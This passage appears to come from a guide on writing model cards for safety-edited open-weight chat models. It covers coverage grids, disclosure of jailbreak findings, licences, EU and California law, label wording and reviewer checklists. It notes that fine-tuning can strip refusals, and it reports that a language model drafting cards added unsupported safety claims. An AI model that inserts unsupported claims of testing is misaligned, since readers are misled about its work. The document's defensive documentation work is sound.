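A small team cannot realistically test every combination of conditions the model might face. Leaving images aside, there are six conditions: another language, a long conversation, tools, a new system prompt, compression and further training. If each is present or absent, there are 64 combinations. Testing each combination with 100 requests for each of the four hazards would produce 25,600 answers, which would take each reader about 213 hours to label. This count still treats all other languages as one and covers only the hazards the team thought of. Casper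 and colleagues similarly conclude that testing every deliberate tampering attack would need too much computing power.

The team can rank the gaps by how people are likely to use the model and how bad a failure would be. If the team expects small shops to build customer chatbots, long conversations come first because nearly every customer will have one. System prompts and fine-tuning on shop data come next. Tool use ranks near the top if the chatbot can issue refunds and near the bottom if it only answers questions. The team can then describe the five or so most important gaps in words, suggest a test for each, and list the rest only in the grid.

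The documentation should also state a default rule, such as "If a hazard, condition or combination is not listed, treat it as untested." Alongside a list of specific tests, this rule is more definite than a stock disclaimer because the reader can see where the evidence stops.

Dating the list also helps, because readers can then tell that a list from October 2026 couldn't have included a new kind of attack discovered in 2027.

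### When a precise list could guide misuse

Someone looking for a model to misuse could use the same grid as a list of things to try, though some entries would help more than others. "Untested in Slovenian" reveals almost nothing, since anyone can download the model and try Slovenian in a few minutes. A measured failure rate saves an attacker some searching. The exact wording that produced the failures is the most sensitive, because people can copy it without any skill.

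The template by Chae and colleagues has a public field for the "most effective bypass method", next to one for the estimated effort. The effort estimate is useful to everybody, but a detailed answer in the method field would amount to instructions for bypassing the edit. Publishers should leave that field blank or name only a broad category.

For most findings, the team can publish the hazard, the condition and the rate, and keep the prompts private. A severe finding may call for less detail. If the model answered most weapons requests in one particular language, for example, the team could write, "We found a serious weakness in at least one language other than English. Do not offer this model to the public in other languages." A responsible developer can act on that warning without knowing which language.

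The team should send the full details to any company it knows is running the model for customers. It should also send them to the parent model's developer, because other models derived from the parent may have the same weakness. The team should fill in the safety contact and disclosure process entries in Chae and colleagues' template so that outsiders can report problems to the team in the same way.

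Reporting a flaw privately achieves less for open-weight models than for ordinary software, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. The report can still lead to a better next release, and hosting companies can add filters. Casper and colleagues note that many developers take part in schemes that reward people for finding flaws, but some major ones don't consistently protect good-faith testers from legal action, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

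A publisher could also use private reporting as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. To guard against this, the team can state on the model card that it reported a weakness, to whom and when, and set a date for publishing more. After 90 days, for example, it could add the prompts' language and the failure rate but still withhold the prompts.

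## Stating intended uses, licence terms and legal duties

The grid of tested and untested conditions also limits which uses the team can honestly recommend. Without a test of long conversations, the team can't yet list a customer chatbot for small shops as an intended use. It can either run that test first or recommend a narrower use that its existing tests cover.

### Deriving intended uses from the tests

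A useful entry names a user, a task, a setting and the tests that support it. The safety card template by Chae and colleagues has a blank space for intended uses and another for discouraged ones, but neither asks for evidence, so the publisher has to add the last item. These entries are invented:

| User | Task | Setting | Supporting tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Studying how refusal training changes a chat model | Single requests in English, on their own machines | 400 harmful and 250 harmless requests, put to the parent and the edited model |
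| Staff at a small shop | Drafting replies to customer emails | One email at a time, in English. A person reads every draft before sending it | The same requests, and 50 more under a shop assistant's system prompt |

The evidence for the second use is weaker. The team chose harmless requests that sound sensitive, so they don't much resemble ordinary emails about late parcels, and nobody has tested whether the drafts are accurate. The use is reasonable mainly because a person reads each draft. Sending the drafts automatically would be a different use, so the entry should state that a person reads them first.

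### Three statements that cards often mix

The phrase "not for medical use" on a model card could mean that the publisher built the model for another purpose, that nobody tested it on medical questions, or that the licence forbids medical use. A hospital needs to know which, because it can deal with the first two by running its own tests but needs the publisher's permission if the licence forbids the use. Of the 30 developers whose policies Klyman examined in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, eight prohibit uses in highly regulated fields, such as giving legal, medical or financial advice.

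OpenAI kept the first two apart for gpt-oss-safeguard when it recommended the models for classifying content and advised against chat. For the invented model, whose parent has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, the team could write:

| Statement | Text on the card |
|---|---|
| Uses we designed the model for | Drafting replies to single customer emails in English, for shop staff who read each draft. Research on refusal training |
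| Uses our tests do not support | Conversations of more than one turn, tool use, languages other than English, and any use after further fine-tuning. The licence allows these uses, but run your own tests first |
| Uses the licence forbids | None. The licence is Apache 2.0. Laws against fraud, threats and harassment still apply |

The last entry is accurate, although it may look odd for a model that the team trained to refuse requests for harassment. The licence doesn't forbid harassment, so a card that listed it as "forbidden by the licence" would be wrong.

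Apache 2.0 lets people put their own terms on a modified version, so the team could choose a stricter licence. That would achieve little here, because the parent is still available without them. A publisher who starts from one of Meta's Llama models has less choice, since Meta's licence includes an acceptable use policy. Some parents come with two sets of terms, and a derivative's model card has to cover both. For example, DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from a larger model's output, fall under both the MIT licence and the licences of the models they started from, according to Chae and colleagues.

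### What "research only" means

A "for research only" statement in a model card is advisory. Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts, and that licences and terms of service don't generally refer to them. Developers frequently release research models under licences without use restrictions, such as Apache 2.0. Companies can then use those models in products, whatever the card says. Some developers omit restrictions on purpose, because a ban on harmful uses could deter researchers who attack models to find their flaws.

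A statement of intended use is more useful if the publisher explains it. The team might write: "We release this model for research on refusal training. We advise against using it in public chatbots because we have not tested long conversations, but the licence permits that use." A reader then knows what kind of research the team had in mind, what needs testing before public deployment, and that the licence allows companies to ignore the advice.

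A limit on how a model may be used is binding only if the publisher puts it in the licence, as some Creative Commons licences do when they ban commercial use. Fewer companies will then probably test the model, and in the European Union the publisher may lose an exemption meant for open-source releases.

### How often cards mention a use policy

Chae and colleagues distinguish three documents by function. The model card provides information, the acceptable use policy sets out what users may and may not do, and the licence grants legal rights. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, 425 (85%) had an explicit licence but only 106 (21.2%) referred to a use policy. The licence was permissive for 307 models (61.4%), usually Apache 2.0 (223) or MIT (63).

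The 21.2% figure counts only models whose cards or licences mention a usage policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. Counting Qwen's 96 models as having a policy would raise the share to about 40%. Excluding the policy seems right for a study of documentation, since users are unlikely to follow a policy they have never seen.

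Of the 106 models with a policy, 89 had it built into a custom licence. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

### Why a permissive licence conflicts with use limits

Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but most of them have the Apache 2.0 licence. Section 2 of that licence gives everyone broad rights to use, change and share the work, and Section 4 lists the conditions for sharing it, none of which concerns what people use it for. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate policy therefore cannot take back some of those rights. On this reading, a company that used a Qwen model for something the policy forbids could point to the licence in its defence.

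They also cite Section 9 of Apache 2.0 as showing that nobody has to accept the licence. This seems to be a mistake, because Section 9 covers offering warranties when passing the work on. The argument from the other two sections doesn't depend on Section 9.

A use policy that restricts people also generally binds them only if they agreed to it or had fair notice of it, whereas an open-source licence is a one-sided grant of permission and works even if the user never accepts it. American courts have tended to be sceptical of terms behind a link that users had no particular reason to notice. A policy that the model card doesn't mention is even less likely to bind users.

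Developers can't easily fix this by adding a list of banned uses to a standard licence such as Apache 2.0, because the modified licence would no longer qualify as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, doesn't allow them to discriminate against fields of activity.

Copyright protects human authorship, and Chae and colleagues think courts are unlikely to extend it to model weights, though there is no settled precedent. If they are right, even a restrictive licence would have to be enforced mainly as a contract. Someone who downloaded a copy re-uploaded by a third party may never have agreed to one with the original developer.

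### A proposed revision of Apache 2.0

Chae and colleagues rewrote Apache 2.0 for open-weight models. Their version replaces references to source code with "Model" and "Output", and it covers rights other than copyright. It attaches Meta's use policy for Llama 4 and lets the licensor end the licence immediately after a serious breach. Under a new section on data, the licence grants no rights over the training data and gives no assurance that the data was lawful.

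One change would require people who publish derivatives to state prominently in a model card that they modified the model, and to keep the original attribution notices. The card would no longer be voluntary but a condition of the licence. This condition is modest, since a publisher could meet it with one sentence, without describing what changed or how the model performed in tests.

The naming rule is hard to apply when several models contribute to a new one. Anyone who uses a model or its output to train another model, and then distributes that model, must begin the new model's name with the original's. The invented team used a parent model, a second model to write the training answers and a third to choose between them. If all three were under the revised licence, the new name would have to begin with three different names.

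### Objections about enforcement and research

A better licence may change little if nobody enforces it. Developers would have to find violations among millions of downloads and then bring lawsuits in several countries, often against someone with far more money. Chae and colleagues concede this and propose measures that don't rely on courts: requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, letting users report violations, giving well-documented models badges and more visibility, and having hubs remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

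These measures depend on hubs, which is a weakness. Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face enforces its own content policy unevenly, which casts doubt on whether it would police a long list of forbidden uses.

The better argument for use policies is that many people follow rules voluntarily. Klyman notes that no court has tested whether developers can enforce the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, a family of licences that ban certain uses, and that few people are paid to try. But most companies and individuals are not bad actors, and a clear policy may influence them. A ban on using a model for debt-collection threats won't stop a fraudster, but a shop owner who reads it will probably comply.

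Another objection is that use limits could discourage research. Chae and colleagues answer that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty, that restrictions would target only specific high-risk uses, and that their framework gives researchers "safe harbors", meaning protection from penalties for legitimate work. However, none of the 11 sections of their draft licence exempts research. A tester who asks the invented model for threatening messages, to count how many it writes, could breach a policy that bans generating threats.

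Researchers have raised this worry before. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers with use policies, which found that none gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. The draft could largely meet the objection by adding a sentence that permits good-faith safety testing and publication of the results.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

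The EU's AI Act places documentation duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly a model that can do many tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an indicative threshold under which a model qualifies if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. They treat a first upload to a public hub as placing the model on the EU market. People outside the EU can also become providers.

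Somebody who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the large-scale risks of the most advanced models, and the EU AI Act presumes it in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission treats a modification as an indicator of significant change if it used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ when it doesn't.

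The invented team is nowhere near this. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Suppose each of the 4,000 answers in the preference pairs is 500 tokens long, including the request, and the team went through them three times. That makes 6 million tokens, so the edit took about 6 × 8 billion × 6 million, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower of the two fallback limits is about 3.3 × 10²², more than 100,000 times as much. To reach it, the team would have to train on roughly 700 billion tokens.

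Although computation is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, it is a poor measure of the effect of safety edits. Removing the refusals from a very capable model takes little computation but could plausibly change its systemic risk a great deal. The guidelines allow for such cases by calling the threshold indicative and requiring a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states more categorically that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. Neither document binds the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the law is final.

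It is also unclear whether publishers who release a modified model under their own name, as nearly everyone on a hub does, take on the provider's responsibility. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, interprets the guidelines as leaving responsibility with the original provider when a change is below the threshold. But it says there may be an exception if the modified model reaches the market under the modifier's name or trademark. That exception would apply to most of the cases the rule covers, and it is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' statement that modifiers become providers "only if" the change is significant. The risk to a small team is probably low, but no court has ruled out the exception.

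Volunteers have further protection because the Act counts a model as made available on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, although the model itself may be free. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109* reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act that exempts people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes, but encourages them to comply voluntarily. This exemption seems to depend on why someone developed the model, so writing "research only" on the card of a commercial product wouldn't help.

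### Duties that remain and the open-source exemption

Even if a modifier becomes a provider, the European Commission requires them to document only the modification. The technical documentation has to cover only what changed, and the copyright policy and public summary of training content only the data used for the change. The record of the hypothetical model's parent, method and 2,000 pairs would already contain much of this information.

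Article 53 of the Act also exempts providers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and separate documentation for companies that build on their models. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

To qualify for the exemption, the provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the guidelines, the information about use must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the capabilities and the limitations. A model card is the obvious place for this, so a provider who leaves out the limitations section could lose the exemption.

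The licence matters too, and several common terms would disqualify it:

- A research-only or non-commercial licence doesn't count as open source under the guidelines. The same words on the card, with Apache 2.0 as the licence, would not affect the exemption.
- Neither does a licence with a limit on the number of users. Klyman gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen-VL, whose licence restricts companies with over 100 million users.
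- Requiring personal data counts as a form of payment unless the data serves only the model's security and brings no commercial gain. A provider who gates a model could therefore probably use the email addresses to warn people about a dangerous fault, but not to advertise.

The guidelines are more lenient about safety restrictions. They accept terms that forbid uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A licence can therefore fail the Open Source Initiative's definition and still count as open source in EU law. A short ban on developing weapons would probably be accepted, but a long policy like Meta's is less certain to be, since another paragraph of the guidelines allows hardly any restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing on the same terms.

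### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time on high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to model providers' duties and still links to the 2025 guidelines. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments don't delay those duties.

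The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduces a ban that affects people who weaken safeguards. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification.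 A publisher therefore can't avoid the ban by omitting the purpose from the model card.

The regulation lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, so removing refusals from an image model and offering the result in an app could be illegal. It is less clear whether weights without an app count as an AI system. The ban on intimate material covers images, video, audio and similar material, so a text-only model like the invented one seems to fall outside it.

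### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Chae and colleagues, it requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million and their models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the earlier formula, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 2 quadrillion tokens to reach that figure, so the act has no practical bearing on the invented team.

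AB 2013, a less well-known California law passed in 2024, comes closer. It has also applied since the start of 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, its size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data. It has no size threshold and covers free releases. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a system also counts as a developer, and substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes how the system performs.

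An edit that cuts harmful answers from 15% to 5% could well meet that description. The law refers to systems and services, so it may not cover weights on a hub. The team can post the summary without settling whether the law applies, which should take an afternoon for 2,000 pairs. It should also check the current text for amendments, because this outline describes the law as originally passed.

### What the invented team has to do

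For a small publisher of an edited 8-billion-parameter chat model, the clearest duties come from the parent's licence:

| Source of the duty | Does it apply? | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's Apache 2.0 licence | Yes | Include a copy of the licence, keep the attribution notices and mark the changed files |
| EU duties of model providers | Almost certainly not | Keep the estimate of computation in case somebody asks |
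| EU ban on intimate and child abuse material | Very unlikely for a text-only model | Check again before adding images or audio |
| California's frontier act | No | Nothing |
| California's AB 2013 | Possibly | Post a summary of the 2,000 pairs on its own website and link to it from the card |

Other laws apply whatever the size of the model. The EU guidelines cover only the AI Act, not other areas of law such as liability and data protection. If the team had copied some of its harassment requests from real messages between named people, data protection law would probably matter far more to it than anything in the table.

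## Writing the label and summary, assembling the card and keeping it current

Once the terms of use are settled, the invented team can write its card. It should start with the name, tags and opening sentences, because many people will read nothing else. The name also tends to last longest. The makers of compressed copies of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL changed the model's description but kept its name. One user surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues put naming ahead of other reforms because "everyone sees the name and remembers it to an extent", while other information is more likely to get lost.

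### Choosing the words

Every wording invites some misreading, but some misreadings are much worse than others.

| Wording | Likely misreading |
|---|---|
| "Safe" | The model is safe for any use, or the hub has checked its behaviour |
| "Safer" | It is safer than other models of its size, when the publisher compared it only with its parent |
| "Safety-tuned" | The tuning worked |
| "Trained to refuse weapons requests" | It refuses all of them, or lacks the knowledge to answer |
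| "Trained to refuse weapons requests, tested on 100" | It passed the test |
| "Trained to refuse weapons requests, answered 11 of 100 harmfully" | The same rate applies in other languages and in long conversations |

"Safe" is an especially poor choice on Hugging Face, which already uses the word for its malware label. "Safety-tuned" accurately describes what the publisher did, but readers will probably think it describes the result.

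Adding "tested on 100" helps less than it seems to, because people often say "tested" when they mean "passed". Giving the number of harmful answers removes that ambiguity, but the card still has to list the untested conditions.

A model's name is too short to include a count. The team could call its model Chat-8B-Instruct-more-refusals, which is ugly but identifies the parent, shows that the parent was the chat version, and gives the direction of the edit. "Realigned" or "refusal-tuned" would not show whether the edit increased or reduced refusals.

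Hugging Face lists a model's tags directly below its name. A tag has no room for a test result, so the team should avoid "safe", "harmless" and "guardrail" and choose tags that describe the method and direction of the edit, such as "preference-training" and "more-refusals". The team should list only English in the language field.

The opening sentences should describe the edit, give the main result next to the parent model's, and name the main side effect and the hazard where the edit works least well. Unfavorable findings belong here because a hosting company that shortens the card is likely to keep the opening and drop the rest.

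### Why a label needs more than two values

If a label has only the values "safe" and "unsafe", its designer has to put untested models under one of them. This is why Hugging Face labelled malicious files "Safe" when its scanners couldn't read them. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded the same malicious file under several names, one scanner flagged it if the name ended in .pkl or .pt, but reported "not a pickle" if the name ended in .skops. They wanted scanners to give a neutral result for unsupported formats, so that users would know the file couldn't be read.

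Labels for behaviour also need a pass mark, because almost every model gives some harmful answers. Suppose the fictional team had set a limit of 10% harmful answers before testing. A hazard passes if the whole 95% interval is below the limit and fails if the measured rate is above it.

| Hazard | Harmful answers | Top of the interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0 of 100 | 3.7% | Passed |
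| Threats | 4 of 100 | 9.8% | Passed |
| Harassment | 5 of 100 | 11.2% | Inconclusive |
| Weapons | 11 of 100 | 18.6% | Failed |
| Self-harm | No test | None | Not tested |

A shop should add a filter for weapons requests and run its own test on self-harm, while harassment needs a larger test. If the only labels were "passed" and a blank, weapons and self-harm would both be blank, and the shop couldn't tell that they need different responses. The publisher also has to print the limit beside the label, because a model that passes at 10% could easily fail at 5%.

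### The Safety Card template

Chae and colleagues offer the most complete template for a card of this kind. It has nine sections.

| Section | Main content |
|---|---|
| 0. Scope | What the card covers, with a statement that it is not a guarantee |
| 1. Identity and deployment | Type, size, access to tools, intended and discouraged uses |
| 2. Heritage | Parent, merges, synthetic data, and other models that influenced this one |
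| 3. Alignment | Stages of safety training, sources of feedback, and attacks tried by testers |
| 4. Observed behaviour | Responses to direct requests, role-play, escalation and jailbreaks, and to medical, legal, self-harm and child-safety topics |
| 5. Safety scores (optional) | Benchmark results and comparisons |
| 6. Limits and gaps | Known failures and untested conditions |
| 7. Notice to makers of derivatives | What they have to retest and rewrite |
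| 8. Related documents | Use policy and licence, and whether they agree with the card |

The template puts a model's origins ahead of its scores, a principle Chae and colleagues call "provenance over benchmarks". They argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which earlier systems influenced its training. Under section 7, anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. After any fine-tuning, they should at least spot-check the main safety scenarios. They should also keep the heritage section and add their own changes to it.

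Many lines in section 4 are single tick boxes, such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks". An empty box could mean that the model failed or that nobody tested it. A few topics have a separate line for recording whether they were tested, and the line on leaking the system prompt offers "resistant", "vulnerable" and "not tested". Every line should offer those three choices. The template also has no entry for over-refusal, the main side effect of the invented edit.

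The length of Chae and colleagues' template is another difficulty. It has well over 100 tick boxes, although they warn against overwhelming readers with disclosure items. The invented team can fill it in as a linked file for specialists and put a much shorter card on the model's page.

### Whether scores should be optional

There are good reasons to make scores optional for most models. Testing is expensive, and a publisher required to test may skip the card altogether. A weak test can also give false comfort, whereas a record of the parent model and the training data takes little effort to produce and is often easier to check.

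These reasons are much weaker when somebody publishes a model for its safety edit, because the publisher is then making a claim about behaviour, for which provenance is poor evidence. In Han and Takahashi's tests, for example, the content-safety model Aegis scored below a model whose publisher had tried to remove its refusals.

The template is also stricter about scores than section 5 suggests. Chae and colleagues strongly recommend section 4 for every open-weight model. Its sample entry, "Refuses 95% of direct requests", is effectively a score, and the section asks for the size of the test set, the judge and the date.

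Publishers of safety-edited derivatives should be required to report the harmful-answer rate and the rate of wrong refusals, each beside the parent model's result on the same test. A publisher who can't afford even a small test can still release the model, but should write "not tested" at the top and keep words like "safe" out of the name.

### The invented model's card

This is the complete text for the model's page. Everything in it is invented.

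> Chat-8B-Instruct-more-refusals, version 1.0. Card updated 2 November 2026.
>
> We trained this English chat model to refuse more requests for help with threats, harassment, fraud and weapons. It still gave harmful answers to 20 of 400 such requests (parent: 60) and wrongly refused 30 of 250 harmless ones (parent: 10). It did worst on weapons.
>
> | Item | Entry |
> |---|---|
> | Parent | ExampleLab/Chat-8B-Instruct, commit 7c41e09 |
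> | Edit | Preference training on 2,000 English pairs, merged into the weights. ExampleWriter-32B wrote the answers and ExampleJudge-12B ranked them. We checked 400 rankings and corrected 31 |
> | Main test | 21 to 25 September 2026, on the 16-bit weights. Single English requests, no system prompt, temperature 0. Two people labelled each answer without knowing which model wrote it |
> | Harmful answers by hazard | Weapons 11, harassment 5, threats 4, fraud 0, out of 100 requests each |
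> | Smaller tests | Portuguese: 9 harmful answers to 100 requests (English: 5). Our 4-bit copy: 26 to 400 |
> | Not tested | Long conversations, tools, other languages, other hazards such as self-harm, general ability, other people's compressed copies. Treat anything not listed as untested |
> | Later changes | Training on 1,000 ordinary emails raised harmful answers on fraud and weapons from 11 to 24 of 200 (parent: 34). Assume that anyone can remove the edit. Retest after any change |
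> | Designed for | Drafting replies to single customer emails in English, with a person reading each draft. Research on refusal training |
> | Not supported by our tests | Public chatbots, tool use, other languages |
> | Licence | Apache 2.0. It permits uses we advise against |
> | From the parent's card, not retested | Training data sources and known biases (version of 2 September 2026) |
> | Details | The linked test record has intervals, settings, the coverage grid and checksums |
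> | Contact | Report harmful answers privately to the address in the security file. Next review: March 2027 |

The card gives counts instead of percentages because counts also show the size of the test. It omits the 50 requests under a shop assistant's system prompt, which are in the linked record with the rest of the grid.

### Reviewing a card in ten minutes

A reviewer could be an engineer choosing a model for a shop or an employee at a hosting company. They can check in ten minutes whether a card is consistent, but not whether it is true.

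1. Identify the parent (two minutes). Open the page named in the `base_model` field. Check that it matches the text of the card, that it is clearly the raw or the chat version, and that the card gives a commit hash.
2. Find the evidence for the safety claim (three minutes). Look for the number of requests, the harmful answers, the wrong refusals, and the parent's results on the same test.
3. Compare the dates (two minutes). If the weights changed after the test, the results belong to an earlier model. On Hugging Face, a score entered without a date gets the date on which somebody added it to the repository, which may be months after the test.
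4. Look for copied text (one minute). Search the parent's card for a sentence or two from the safety section.
5. Look up the training data (two minutes). Han and Takahashi tested a derivative of Llama 3.1 8B whose card had no safety note. It scored 17.5 points below Meta's chat version on their four-part average. The publisher had listed a training dataset called "sft-harm-data", which would have been a fair warning.

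Reviewers should expect most cards to be incomplete. Of the 2,688 small derivatives that Han and Takahashi collected, only 65 (2.4%) had a card that documented the task, the method, the dataset and some safety measure, so rejecting every model with an incomplete card would leave almost none to choose from.

### What to rerun

For safety-critical deployments, Han and Takahashi recommend measuring a derivative model before deciding whether to release or block it. The reviewer should test the exact file they plan to run, with their own system prompt.

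A rerun of 100 new requests, spread over the same four hazards, is a reasonable check on the invented card. If the true harmful-answer rate is 5%, the rerun will produce 11 or more harmful answers only about 1% of the time. If the rate is 7.6%, the top of the team's interval, this will happen about one time in seven. Eleven harmful answers would be a good reason to write to the team, but not proof that its claim was false.

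The reviewer should also relabel a sample of the publisher's saved answers and ask how the publisher combined the judges' labels, since a publisher could report only the rule that gave the highest gain without stating anything false. Han and Takahashi tried several rules on the same answers from their Llama derivatives. Their patch's safety gain was 8.5 points by majority vote, 26.6 when one vote for "safe" was enough to count an answer as safe, and 1.2 when they ignored the judges and searched for phrases such as "I cannot".

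### When to reject a model

Some findings justify rejecting a model, at least until the publisher fixes the problem:

- The safety results on the card are the parent's own, presented as results for the derivative.
- The weights changed after the tests, and nobody has repeated them.
- The weights don't match the named parent. This may be an honest mistake, but it makes every comparison on the card meaningless.
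- The publisher describes a test but can't produce any of the model's answers when asked.
- The reviewer's intended use is among the untested conditions, and the reviewer has no time to test it.

An honest "not tested" shouldn't count against the publisher. If reviewers penalised it, publishers would learn to leave gaps out of their cards.

### Keeping the card current

Any change to the weights should produce a new version number, and every test result should go back to "not tested" until somebody repeats the test. The team shouldn't replace the files under the old version number, because people who had checked version 1.0 would then download a different model without noticing. Corrections to the card's text need only a new date. If the team fills in the `new_version` field on each old page, Hugging Face links all of those pages directly to the latest version.

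The team can use the hub's list of derivatives to find compressed copies, but only those whose publishers named the parent. The team can't force anyone to describe a copy properly, since Apache 2.0 doesn't require it. A short notice that publishers can paste in would probably help: "4-bit copy of Chat-8B-Instruct-more-refusals 1.0. The original's safety results come from the 16-bit weights. Nobody has tested this copy."

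The team should respond to reports of new failures quickly and modestly. Suppose a user reports that the model helps with threats after ten friendly messages, and the team repeats the conversation ten times with different wording and gets three harmful answers. The team should add that result to the card with the date and change threats in long conversations from "untested" to "partly" tested in the grid. It should also announce the failure, because few users will trace it on their own. When a flaw is found in a parent model, the publishers and users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues mostly test their own models and do little to trace dependencies systematically.

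If the failure is serious, the team may have to withdraw the model. It should then remove the files but keep the page, with the reason for the withdrawal in the first line. People who hold copies may follow a link back to the page, and they would get no warning if it were deleted. Even with a warning, they may keep using the old version. Digregorio and colleagues found that versions of the Keras software from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer releases, including ones that fixed critical security flaws. They present this as a hint rather than proof of how slowly people update.

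Small teams also break up. If nobody will maintain the model after March 2027, the card should state that, which is much better than listing a contact address that nobody reads.

### Cards drafted by language models

A team with little time may want a language model to write the card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer tested this on 48 popular Hugging Face models in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). They removed each model's card and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining text files and any associated paper. Gemini had to cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain an answer.

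Twenty-six of the 48 cards (54%) had no factual errors, and the others had one to three faulty sections. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were plausible guesses with no source.

These figures may be too favourable for derivatives, because Toma and colleagues excluded them and chose models with long, detailed cards. Papers were the most useful input, and a small team's derivative seldom has one. Language models also did the grading, and one of the two main graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written the cards. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't recover the details of a test that nobody recorded.

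In one of the errors, Gemini gave a technical setting for the speech model whisper-large-v3 as 80. It took that value from the paper, which describes an earlier version, while the model's own configuration file has 128. A program that drafts the invented team's card could make the same kind of error by taking the parent's safety results from the parent's paper.

The same researchers also had an earlier Gemini model rearrange the existing cards under standard headings and told it to add nothing. It kept a median of 93.8% of the information, but only 47.9% in the worst case. It still added unsupported text to 10% of the sections, most often those on intended users and ethics. For example, it added broad claims about safety practices to the DeepSeek-V2-Chat card.

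Such claims are dangerous because readers tend to expect them. "The developers tested the model extensively for harmful outputs" would look normal on almost any card, and a hurried publisher could approve it without noticing that no one ran such a test. Missing caveats are also a concern, as 12 of the generated cards had none, compared with three of the 48 human-written cards.

A language model can still help with layout and plain wording, but the team should write the sentences about tests, intended uses and gaps itself. An ordinary script should copy the numbers from the team's test log. The team should also link every mention of a test to saved answers, and must delete the sentence if there are none.

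### What hubs could do

Hubs could make some fields compulsory. Users in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues chose a mandatory card template as one of their top three reforms, and one user called enforcement "a small step" because Hugging Face already has a template. But publishers under time pressure may fill compulsory fields with placeholders. A hub would probably get better answers by asking publishers of safety-edited models three short questions about the parent model, the direction of the edit and the test results. It would have to accept "not tested" as an answer, because some publishers would otherwise make up results.

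The hub already stores both cards, so it could easily mark copied safety passages with the warning "This text also appears on the parent's card." Blocking the copy would be excessive, since someone who publishes a compressed version may have good reasons to quote the original.

Automatic expiry of test results looks like the most useful change. The hub can detect when the weights change, so it could mark older results as belonging to a previous version without judging whether any claim is true. Hugging Face's newer format for test scores has an optional field for the version of the test data but none for the version of the model, so Hugging Face would have to add one first.

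Independent results would address the problem of self-reporting more directly. But model authors can close outsiders' submissions on Hugging Face. They can also hide results on their own pages, according to Evaluation Cards, a website that collects test results in a common format. Protecting every submission would let rivals post false scores. A fairer rule would keep a disputed result visible if it comes with saved answers, and show the author's reply beside it.

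Badges are popular, and none of the publishers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues expected them to be hard to adopt, but their meaning is less clear. Hugging Face's "verified" badge only records where a test ran. *Community Evals* (2026), the Hugging Face post that announced the badges, claimed that they "prove that the results can be reproduced", but one recorded run doesn't prove that a second would give the same result. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* uses "verified" for results submitted through the organisation's own account, so a false score from the developer could also get a checkmark. The labels "run by the hub" and "sent by the developer" would be clearer.

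Chae and colleagues also suggest signing cards cryptographically. A signature would show who wrote a card and whether anyone had altered it since, which would help with copies, but a signed card can still be wrong.

### Costs and the problem of self-reporting

Most of the time spent on a good card goes into testing. At the earlier estimate of half a minute per answer, each of the invented team's two readers spent about 19 hours reading 2,300 test answers. Writing the card might take an afternoon. A large company could easily spare the time for testing, but it would take two volunteers several weekends.

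Compulsory testing could therefore drive small publishers off a hub while large ones stay. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that mandated disclosure can harm competition and prefer voluntary standards that vary with the level of risk. Hubs could reduce the cost of testing by providing shared sets of test requests and free computing time for models with a safety edit. Publishers can train on public requests, so a hub would need to keep some private.

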